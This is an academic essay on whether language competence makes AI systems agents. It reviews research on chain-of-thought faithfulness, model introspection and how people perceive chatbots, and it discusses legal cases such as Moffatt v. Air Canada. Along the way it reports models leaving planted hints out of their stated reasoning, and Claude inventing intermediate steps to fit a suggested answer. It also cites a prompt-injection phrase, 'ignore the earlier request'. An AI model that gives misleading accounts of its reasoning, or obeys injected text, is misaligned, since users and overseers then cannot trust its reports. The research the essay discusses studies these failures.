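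*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests part of this. The researchers changed an agent's surroundings without making the task harder or easier, as mirroring a maze would, and the agent still performed well. It also handled tasks that required reaching one goal in order to reach another. But it did worse as tasks got harder, which may reflect limited ability more than a weak hold on the goal, and things that only looked like goals affected its behaviour. The agent was therefore steadier than Perrier and Bennett's description suggests, though it could still be distracted.

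A web page that contains the words "ignore the earlier request" may divert a language agent from comparing prices, because the page and the user's request both reach it as text. DreamerV3 can only play the game it trained on, but verbal instructions can't divert it from looking for diamonds.

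## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

A language agent that takes its orders and plans as text can also produce text about why it acted. Symons and Abumusab doubt that this ability is significant, since a chatbot may be able to discuss its reasons afterwards without being able to reflect on them. They cite no experiments for this, and few existed when they wrote in 2023.

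Their doubt combines two questions. The first is whether the stated reason is what produced the behaviour, and the second is whether the system can do anything with a reason once it has stated it. Nearly all the experiments since then address the first question. Some test explanations that a model gives after acting, some test reasoning that it writes before answering, and others test reports on its internal states. A model's accuracy may differ greatly across the three.

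### How Claude adds two numbers

The best-known case of a wrong explanation comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers looked for patterns of activity in the network that correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6, and traced which patterns influenced which. They found that Claude uses two routes at once. One produces a rough estimate, near 92. The other works out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together they give 95.

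When researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer to an addition problem, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach that method, but Claude had not used it. According to Anthropic, this is probably because Claude learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned the explanation from texts in which people explain addition, but it learned to add internally by trial and correction, which produced a method that no text described.

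So even a correct explanation from Claude could be correct only by coincidence. If training had produced a network that carries the 1, the same explanation would have been true, but Claude would have written it for the same reason.

But the example is weaker evidence for Symons and Abumusab's doubt than it looks, because it concerns how Claude added, not why. A tennis player usually can't say how she times a backhand, but she knows she is trying to keep the ball in play. The same research also found something closer to a reason. When Claude had to continue a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before starting the next line, then wrote a line that led up to it. When the researchers suppressed that representation, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. The planned rhyme was therefore an operative reason for the words before it, and the researchers could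 establish this without asking Claude.

They also acknowledge that their method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, even for short prompts. So it can reveal a cause that an explanation omits, but can't easily prove that a cause is absent.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can also introduce a reason themselves and check whether the model states it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and an accurate account of the model's reasoning should mention it.

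Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave a model several worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asked whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. With ordinary examples, the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, and answered "plausible". When A was the right answer in every example and stood for "implausible" in this question, the model wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf, and answered "implausible". Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

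Those models reasoned in writing because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained reasoning models to do so by default, and these models more often acknowledge what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a planted cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without this training. In the same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint and got lower figures. When a hint had changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 39 per cent of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25 per cent.

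In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and depended little on model size.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's test and 39 and 59 per cent in two other studies, so there is evidently no single figure for how often a model states its real reasons. Young suggests that he got a higher figure than Chen and colleagues because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous and the model may have changed. The choice of judge matters a lot, as a second way of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent.

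The kind of hint matters too:

| Hint in Young's test | Answers that switched | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

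Young concludes that models mention social pressure less often than rule-breaking. That may be right, but the lowest figure could partly be due to chance. He tried each hint 5,976 times and counted every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint. If adding any sentence to a question changed a model's answer one time in ten, and a third of those changes landed on the hinted option, there would be about 200 such switches for every hint. They would make up 6 per cent of the switches after the stolen answer, but 31 per cent of those after the supposed earlier conversation. In those cases, leaving the hint out of the reasoning would be accurate, because the hint's content didn't cause the switch. Chance on this scale can't explain much of the failure to mention the professor, however, because 200 switches would be only a tenth of the total for that hint.

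Models may also be less likely to acknowledge helpful hints than harmful ones. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

Young also searched for telltale words, such as "professor", in the models' reasoning and in their final replies. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they recognise. A simpler explanation is that he told the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for reasons, so leaving them out need not be concealment.

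These situations are artificial, but the problem also arises without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes inconsistencies that reveal it, such as different lines of reasoning for the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe, and yes again when asked whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine, with a sensible-looking argument each time. The facts about the rivers can't have produced both answers. The paper finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful than others, though not entirely faithful.

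In one case, Anthropic researchers observed Claude building an argument to fit an answer they had suggested. They gave it a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't compute, and suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Claude changed its steps to fit it.

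Claude's stated reason was false, but this makes its behaviour look more goal-directed, because it adjusted its steps to reach a particular result. An unfaithful explanation is therefore poor evidence of which reason a system acted on, but it isn't evidence that the system had no reason.

### Changing what the model wrote

A planted hint can expose a reason that the model left out, but it can't establish whether the reasons the model wrote had any effect. To test that, Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and then checked whether the answer changed.

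In earlier tests, changing a model's written reasoning often did not change its answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises this finding as showing that models can reach the correct answer even after such changes. How much the answer depended on the written steps varied greatly from task to task, and on most tasks larger models depended on them less. This makes sense if larger models can solve more problems without writing anything down, just as an accountant who writes out 7 × 8 to satisfy a client could get 56 without writing it.

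If researchers insert an error into a model's stated reasoning and its answer doesn't change, the result is ambiguous. Suppose they insert the claim that a dozen is ten into a calculation about eggs. One model may write that a dozen is actually twelve and correct the total. Another may continue as if the claim weren't there and still reach the right number. Both answers are correct, but only the first model has examined the inserted claim and rejected it.

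The two methods are most useful together. A language agent choosing between two hotels might write that it prefers the one nearer the station. If researchers edit the distances in its reasoning and it then picks the other hotel, distance was one of its real reasons. If they also find that it switches whenever a hotel is labeled "recommended", but never mentions the label, distance was only part of the reason. A person choosing a hotel would probably give a similarly incomplete account.

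If changing a model's written reason changes what it does, the words are part of how it acts. Bermúdez's argument left open whether a flaw in a language model's written thought would affect what the model does next. The experiments suggest that it does on some tasks and not on others. Better performance after writing can't settle whether a model uses what it wrote, because the TacitVLA robots gained as much from learning to write reasoning as from consulting it.

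### Predicting its own behaviour

People supposedly know their own minds better than others do. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as which of two options it would favour in a given situation, and trained a second model to predict the same answers from a record of the first model's behaviour. Both models had the same record to learn from, so any advantage the first had in predicting itself had to come from something other than that record.

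Meta's Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained a model to behave differently, its predictions moved towards the new behaviour. But the models failed at harder versions of the task, such as predicting features of a long text they would write.

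A model could predict how it would answer a question by working out the answer and then describing it, much as someone might predict her order in a restaurant by imagining the menu. That is a real form of self-knowledge about what the model will do, but it doesn't require any access to the reasons behind the answer.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage when they tested grammar. They had 21 models judge whether sentences were grammatical, then compared those judgments with the probabilities each model assigned to the sentences. If a model can consult its own knowledge of language, its judgments should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's, but they didn't. Unlike Binder's models, these had not been trained to predict their own behavior, so the ability may be a narrow skill that a model has to learn for each purpose.

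Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. Fenoglio notes that some require a report to depend causally on the internal state, others require knowledge that outsiders couldn't have, and others ask only that the system model itself reliably. Song, Hu and Mahowald, writing with the philosopher Harvey Lederman, defend the second requirement. A language model's temperature setting controls how random its word choices are. If a model correctly guesses from its wild last paragraph that its temperature is high, any reader of that paragraph could have made the same guess.

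### Asking about a thought that researchers inserted

Researchers can check a model's report on its internal state only if they know what the state is, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, puts a known state into the model. The experiments, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, begin by recording the model's activity when a prompt asks it about a word such as "dust". Subtracting the average activity for other words leaves a pattern that represents dust. Lindsey then adds this pattern to the model's activity while asking the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

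A correct answer counts only if the model reports noticing something before it uses the word. Otherwise, the injection might make it write "dust", and it could then notice the word by reading its own output. At the best strength and place in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting any thought and added that the ocean remained calm. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions.

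These figures imply that the model's reports are worth much more when they are positive. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a version of the test that tells the model to expect an injection on half the trials. Suppose a model with Opus 4.1's rates takes 200 such trials. It would correctly report 20 of the 100 injected thoughts and raise no false alarms. Of the 180 remaining trials, 80 would contain a thought that it had failed to report, or 44 per cent. So if it says that it notices something, it is probably right, but if it says that it notices nothing, the chance of an injection has only fallen from 50 to 44 per cent. (The true rate of false alarms may be slightly above zero, since 100 trials are few.)

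Much of what the model adds can't be checked. It may write that a thought feels intrusive or intense, but Lindsey warns that it may have made this up, partly because of the prompt. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model gave 2 answers out of 50 that suggested it had noticed the injection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments matters more for agency because it concerns the model's intentions. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. But if they had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the network's earlier activity, the model tended to accept the word as its own. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model must have drawn on a trace of its earlier internal activity.

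This is some evidence against Symons and Abumusab's suggestion about architecture. A chatbot that explains itself has more information than the words on the screen, and at least some models use that information to distinguish what they meant to say from what they merely output. But researchers can easily fake this information. When the model accepted "bread" as intended, it claimed an intention that the researchers had planted.

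Models also have some control over these states. Lindsey asked them to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The network's activity then resembled the pattern for aquariums more than it did when aquariums weren't mentioned. The resemblance also increased, though less, when Lindsey told the models not to think about aquariums, much as people have trouble not thinking of something when they try.

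The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the two newest did best, so later models may well be more reliable. Models that had only learned to continue text, without training as assistants, did no better than chance at detecting injected thoughts, so fluency alone is not enough for this ability. Lindsey stresses that the mechanisms could be shallow and specialised, and does not claim that models have human-like self-awareness.

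In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied a related subject, the internal representations that a model can put into words. This bears on agency because a representation can guide a model's behaviour even when the model can't report it. The two routes Claude uses to add numbers seem to be examples.

### People are often wrong about their reasons

Failures like these look less damaging because people also do badly on similar tests. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they praised the knit or the sheerness. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

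Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their behaviour by consulting common beliefs about what causes such behaviour. Their evidence was that people's explanations tended to match the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation, so in these cases people had no advantage over an observer. Binder and colleagues later made the same comparison between models. Nisbett and Wilson's proposal is close to Anthropic's account of why Claude claimed to have carried the 1.

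In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. On some trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Researchers call this choice blindness. Opus 4.1 did better when it disowned the word "bread", but a word that makes no sense in context is much easier to reject than a similar face.

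The shoppers were wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings, but they were still agents, because they wanted good stockings, compared the pairs and chose one. So a chatbot's wrong explanation of its choice doesn't seem to prove that it isn't an agent.

But if people also give false explanations easily, then a fluent explanation is weaker evidence of agency in anyone. This hardly matters for a shopper, because there is plenty of other evidence that she is an agent. She came to the shop to buy something, she can pay for it, and she will be annoyed if it tears. For a chatbot without tools, talk may be most of the evidence.

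The human experiments also involve choices where little is at stake and the options are nearly the same. By contrast, someone who drives to the chemist because her son has a fever knows why she is driving there, since she formed the plan for that reason. Tests with planted hints are also unrepresentative, because researchers design them to expose false explanations. Neither kind of experiment measures how often ordinary explanations are true.

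A false explanation can also shape what a person does later. In a 2014 follow-up, Johansson and colleagues had people choose again between the same faces. Those who had been given the face they rejected were now more likely to prefer it. The reason they invented had become, to some extent, a reason they acted on. The same could happen with a chatbot within a conversation, because its explanation becomes part of the text it continues from. If the chatbot has no memory between conversations, the effect ends with that conversation.

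### What reflection requires beyond an accurate report

Reflecting on a reason includes judging whether it is a good one, and that judgement must be able to change the goal or the action. A car's warning light accurately indicates low oil pressure, and it lights up because the pressure is low, but nobody would say that the car reflects on its oil.

It is possible to report a motive accurately without being able to change it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict can describe his craving perfectly and still give in to it. Similarly, in 7,161 of Young's cases, a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint and the model gave the hinted answer, even though the hint was always wrong. This doesn't prove that the models couldn't resist, because Young counted only cases in which the answer had switched. That excludes any case in which a model noticed the hint, distrusted it and kept its answer. Some models may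 also have had a decent reason to follow the hint, just as a student may, on reflection, trust a professor's opinion over her own guess.

Fenoglio holds that even perfectly accurate self-reports would not be commitments, and that no test of behaviour could show otherwise. But an experimenter can check whether challenging a stated reason leads to revision.

Suppose a language agent ranks job applicants, and researchers find by reordering the files that it favours whoever comes first. They could ask it to explain its ranking and then point out the effect of the order. If it can reflect, its later rankings should stop depending on the order while its preference for relevant experience stays the same. The researchers should also give a comparison group of identical agents a false criticism, such as that they favour applicants with short names. An agent that changes its rankings just as readily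 in response to the false criticism is only being compliant. The most convincing result would be an agent that reviewed its own past rankings, discovered the effect of the order unprompted, and corrected it. None of the experiments described above tests this.

Such an agent would have revised how it pursues its goal, which is easier than revising the goal itself. It might instead conclude that the criteria it received are unfair and refuse to rank anyone by them. Symons and Abumusab meant this kind of revision when they wrote that chatbots couldn't rethink the purposes of their actions. Today's chatbots do refuse some requests, but a refusal may only reflect a rule that developers trained into them. A refusal would be better evidence of reflection if it depended on the reason the agent gave. Researchers could test this by making the criteria fair, changing nothing else, and seeing whether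 the agent then agreed to rank people.

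## Studies of how people judge machines that talk

Most people who use a chatbot form an impression of it by talking to it, not by editing its reasoning or reordering a pile of job applications to see what it does. On the attributive reading, the claim about language is that people treat a machine as more of an agent when it talks. Few studies test this by showing people the same machine talking and silent, then asking how well it can plan, choose and act. Many change the machine's voice or wording instead, and many measure something close to agency, such as consciousness, humanness or blame.

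### Perceived and actual agency

Snackbot was a robot that delivered snacks to people over several months. It moved by itself, but a human operator chose its destinations, controlled its head and mouth remotely, and picked its remarks from prepared scripts. In *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, Jackson and Williams (2021) use Snackbot to distinguish perceived from actual agency. Perceived agency is the agency a system has at the user's level of description, which covers only what the user can observe, while actual agency is the agency it has at the developer's level, which includes how the system works.

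At either level, they count something as an agent if it meets three conditions from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders: it and its surroundings can affect each other, it can change its state without an outside trigger, and its interactions can change the rules by which it behaves. Snackbot meets all three at the level of someone ordering a snack but is not an agent at the level of its developers, although the robot and its operator together may be.

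Jackson and Williams add that most current systems, including deep neural networks, are not agents at the developer's level, because learning only updates their state according to fixed rules. But they concede that humans aren't agents at the level of molecules in the brain either, and they set that level aside because it isn't useful. This leaves it unclear why the developer's level should decide whether a robot is an agent. It is safer to define perceived agency simply as the agency people judge a system to have, and actual agency as the agency it has regardless of who is observing it. Anyone who thought that Snackbot chose its own words, for example, was mistaken about its actual agency.

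Symons and Abumusab also don't treat users' impressions as decisive evidence of agency, mainly because companies have a commercial reason to make those impressions misleading. They expect gut reactions to become less reliable as products get better at exploiting human psychology. They don't simply defer to developers either, because developers may be surprised by the role their creations come to play in people's lives.

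### Politeness without belief

People can treat a machine as an agent without believing that it is one. Symons and Abumusab mention a user who wrote to a chatbot, "I know you are not real", but still thanked it and wanted to send it pictures of a family trip to Disneyland. Takayama (2011), in *Perspectives on agency*, distinguishes how people perceive a robot's agency in the moment from how they perceive it on reflection. In these terms, the user thanked the chatbot in the moment but thought on reflection that it was not real.

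In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people who had worked with a computer tutor rated it more kindly when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. Jackson and Williams note that people apply norms of politeness to computers that produce language, even though they know computers have no feelings. We therefore can't learn how much agency people think a machine has by counting their compliments or thank-yous.

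### Changing only how the machine talks

Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley (2016) had people read a text or hear someone speak it, then guess whether a person or a computer had created it. Over four experiments, people were more likely to guess a person when they heard a voice. A silent video of the speaker with subtitles didn't have this effect, and neither did a voice that lacked natural variation in pace and intonation.

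The result is well controlled, but it doesn't concern linguistic competence, because the words were the same with and without the voice. Participants also judged who had written the text, which is different from judging how much the writer can do. A person may be sure that a human wrote a shopping list without learning anything about the writer's ability to plan.

In an online experiment by Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024), 2,165 people in the United States used a simulated language model that answered in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". People found it more humanlike, and its information more accurate, when it also spoke. The word "I" made the information seem more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts the researchers tried. This is only weak evidence that first-person pronouns make people see an agent, since people can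 trust an answer without thinking its source has plans.

Conversational skill is closer to linguistic competence. Ryan Schuetzler and colleagues (2020) compared versions of a chatbot that differed in how varied their replies were and how closely the replies fitted what the person had typed. People found the more skilful versions more humanlike. But "humanlike" is vague, and someone could choose it because the chatbot seemed warm or funny.

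Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy (2023) came closer to comparing the same machine with and without language. They asked 940 people to judge a driver whose AI assistant gave warnings either by speaking or by making the steering wheel vibrate. Participants called the assistant a tool but still held it partly responsible for what happened, and whether it spoke made no significant difference. They did not divide responsibility this way when the driver used an ordinary navigation instrument. So the belief that the device was intelligent seems to have mattered more than its use of words. But a spoken warning is very short, and an hour of conversation might have had an effect.

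People can also respond differently to the same robot without any change in what it says. When we act and something follows, we tend to perceive the two events as closer together in time than they were. *Observed non-humanoid Robot Actions Induce Vicarious Agency When Perceived as Social Actors* reports a similar effect in people who watched a robot act after playing a social game with it, but not in those who had first handled it as a mechanical object. People can't easily adjust their responses on this measure to be polite, but it measures how they perceive time and is only weak evidence of which abilities they would credit the robot with.

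Even babies who can't yet talk respond to signs of communication. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, an object's ability to communicate often matters more to them than its physical resemblance to typical agents. In a 1998 experiment by Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey, one-year-olds turned to look where a faceless furry object had turned, as if following its gaze, if it had earlier beeped in response to them. The object used no words. The babies apparently treated it as an agent because it took turns with them, which a chatbot also does but which doesn't require language.

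### What people answer in surveys

Surveys of this subject usually build on a 2007 study in which Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people about the mental abilities of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) explains that the answers reduced to two dimensions. One was agency, which covers planning and acting, and the other was experience, which covers sensations and feelings.

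Their list of abilities under agency included communication, planning, memory and self-control. A talking machine therefore gets a higher agency score partly because it talks. If it scores well only on communication, the result shows only that it has language. A fair test of the attributive reading would leave out communication and check whether people also think the machine plans better.

In the 2025 study, 975 people rated 26 entities. According to the Sentience Institute, participants rated AI systems as a group between inanimate objects and ants in agency. They rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. They held Tesla's self-driving car more responsible for harm than any other AI, and about as responsible as a chimpanzee. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because a car can kill somebody, but it suggests that people don't assign the most blame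 to the AI that talks best.

The participants rated ants, which have no language in the ordinary sense, above the AI systems as a group, which included chatbots. Some chatbots may have scored above the group average, and people might rate today's language agents higher. But on this evidence, the general public doesn't share the view, which Symons and Abumusab report as almost universal, that talking systems have more agency than systems without language. That agreement may hold mainly among philosophers.

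One study seems to suggest the opposite. ISPR's *Most users think ChatGPT is conscious, survey finds* (2024) describes a survey of 300 people in the United States by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming. About two thirds allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT has experiences. That is much weaker than thinking it is conscious, because the two thirds include everyone who didn't choose the lowest point on a long scale. Many people may have given ChatGPT a low score for experience, which would fit reasonably well with the comparison to a rock.

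Colombatto concludes that conversation alone can lead us to think that something very unlike us has a mind. People who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it, but the survey didn't assign anyone to use it more or less. People who already suspected that it was conscious may have enjoyed talking to it more, and so used it more. The question was also about consciousness rather than agency, and someone can think that a system plans well but feels nothing.

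The sociologists Anicker and Flaßhoff (2024) used an experiment with ChatGPT to ask more directly about agency. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), report that in the questionnaire afterwards some people treated the chatbot as an agent and others did not, so fluent conversation evidently didn't convince everyone. The difference may lie partly in the people. Jackson and Williams cite a theory by Levin and colleagues that a person's loneliness, for instance, affects how much agency they see in a robot.

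### Why the claim is attractive

These findings partly explain the claim's appeal. People often attribute little agency to chatbots when they stop to rate them, but they are more inclined to see them as agents during a conversation. The Uehiro Oxford Institute suggests that this link between communication and agency may be hard to override because communication normally makes sense only between agents. Until recently, it was safe to infer a capable agent from good conversation, because anyone who could converse well also had goals and could act on them.

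Some of these impressions are correct. Johanna Seibt and colleagues argue that people sometimes perceive a robot's real, non-human social capacities rather than imagining human ones. If a user notices that a chatbot has remembered her earlier objection and changed its advice, she is right about what it did. She is mistaken only if she infers that it also cares whether she takes the advice. So the attributive reading gives a reason to distrust how obvious it feels that linguistic competence makes an artifact more of an agent, but it doesn't show that the claim is an illusion.

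### People who make a chatbot seem like an agent

*Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance* (Maeda and Stark, 2025) argues that chatbots come to seem like social agents because developers, designers and users all "animate" them, as do the surrounding culture and institutions. For example, a company might give a companion chatbot a name, a cheerful voice and a story about its weekend. When a user asks how the weekend went and the chatbot answers in character, each side's contribution makes the other's seem more natural.

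Giving a chatbot a name and an invented personal story doesn't require more linguistic competence. The chatbot could write just as well without claiming to have had a weekend, and Symons and Abumusab note that DeepMind built Sparrow to avoid this kind of pretence. An impression of agency that disappears when a designer removes the name and the story is not evidence of what the language model can do.

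Maeda and Stark are concerned with serious harm, including suicides after people used AI companions. They argue that current remedies fail because they overlook how many people contribute to the effect, and that governance should cover all of them. On their account, the agency that users see in a companion belongs partly to the people who built and promoted it.

### Agency as accountability

Timaite and Castelle argue that something becomes an agent when others treat it as answerable for what it does, and that whether they do so can vary with the observer and the situation. In their view, agency isn't a property of an individual, and there is no actual agency behind the perceived one. They criticise Symons and Abumusab for still treating agency as such a property, and they consider talk of "increasing" agency to be nonsense. If they are right, a system has no degree of agency for language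 to raise.

Timaite and Castelle borrow two notions from the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and foresee how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and that rights and duties apply to it. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of agents that AI researchers published in the 1990s. All six mentioned some form of flexibility, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any element of accountability.

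In one of their own examples, California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. A car that loses its permission loses an entitlement, which is part of its accountability, but it can still brake, change lanes and anticipate a cyclist as well as before. As with AbuMusab's condition of social acceptance, a change in attitudes removes a status without changing the car's flexibility, and so without changing its capacity to act.

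People's attitudes toward a system can still change its effects. If users stop trusting a chatbot's advice, it will change fewer of their plans, much as a manager has less influence once her staff stop listening. The chatbot then has fewer opportunities to influence people, though its abilities are the same.

Timaite and Castelle could reply that this assumes flexibility is what counts. The disagreement is partly over the word "agent", but their use of it makes it hard to see how anybody could be mistaken about a machine's agency. They say that language models are agents for researchers who study whether the models deceive people, because those researchers already treat them as accountable, but not for everyone else. By that reasoning, someone who thought Snackbot's scripted remarks were its own would have been right that it was an agent for her, until she met the operator.

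They also suggest asking someone who uses an AI agent, "Would you blame it for a failure?" and "Would you give it a gift and expect it to return the favour?" They think blaming today's models would seem strange, or at least pointless, because the models don't continue to learn. But that reason concerns what the models can do. Parents similarly hold children to promises only once the children can keep them.

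Their strongest point is a political one, that a company may be able to shift blame onto its product by convincing the public that the product acts independently. They call this "agency washing".

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada came close to trying this in a small claims case in British Columbia. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on the airline's website while looking for a flight. It indicated that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Employees later told him that the airline didn't allow this.

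In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024) replied that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, he awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, roughly what the missed discount had cost him.

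The outcome of Moffatt's case against Air Canada didn't depend on whether the chatbot was an agent. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* lists five things Moffatt had to establish: the airline owed him a duty of care, the information was wrong, the airline had been negligent in giving it, he relied on it, and he lost money by doing so. The same mistake could have met all five conditions if it had come from a page of plain text or from a clerk on the telephone, who is clearly an agent. Companies are normally liable for what their employees tell customers on their behalf, so Air Canada would probably have lost even if Rivers had decided that its chatbot could act.

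Rivers also had little basis for judging the chatbot's abilities, because Air Canada hadn't explained how it worked. The ruling's legal weight is modest too. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) treats it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

Companies don't always lose. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because OpenAI's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the output as fact. The same month, a Florida judge ruled in a suit against the company behind Character.AI, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had talked to its companion chatbot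 and had killed himself. The judge allowed most of her case to proceed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution. Like Rivers, both courts could decide what the company owed without deciding whether its chatbot had done anything.
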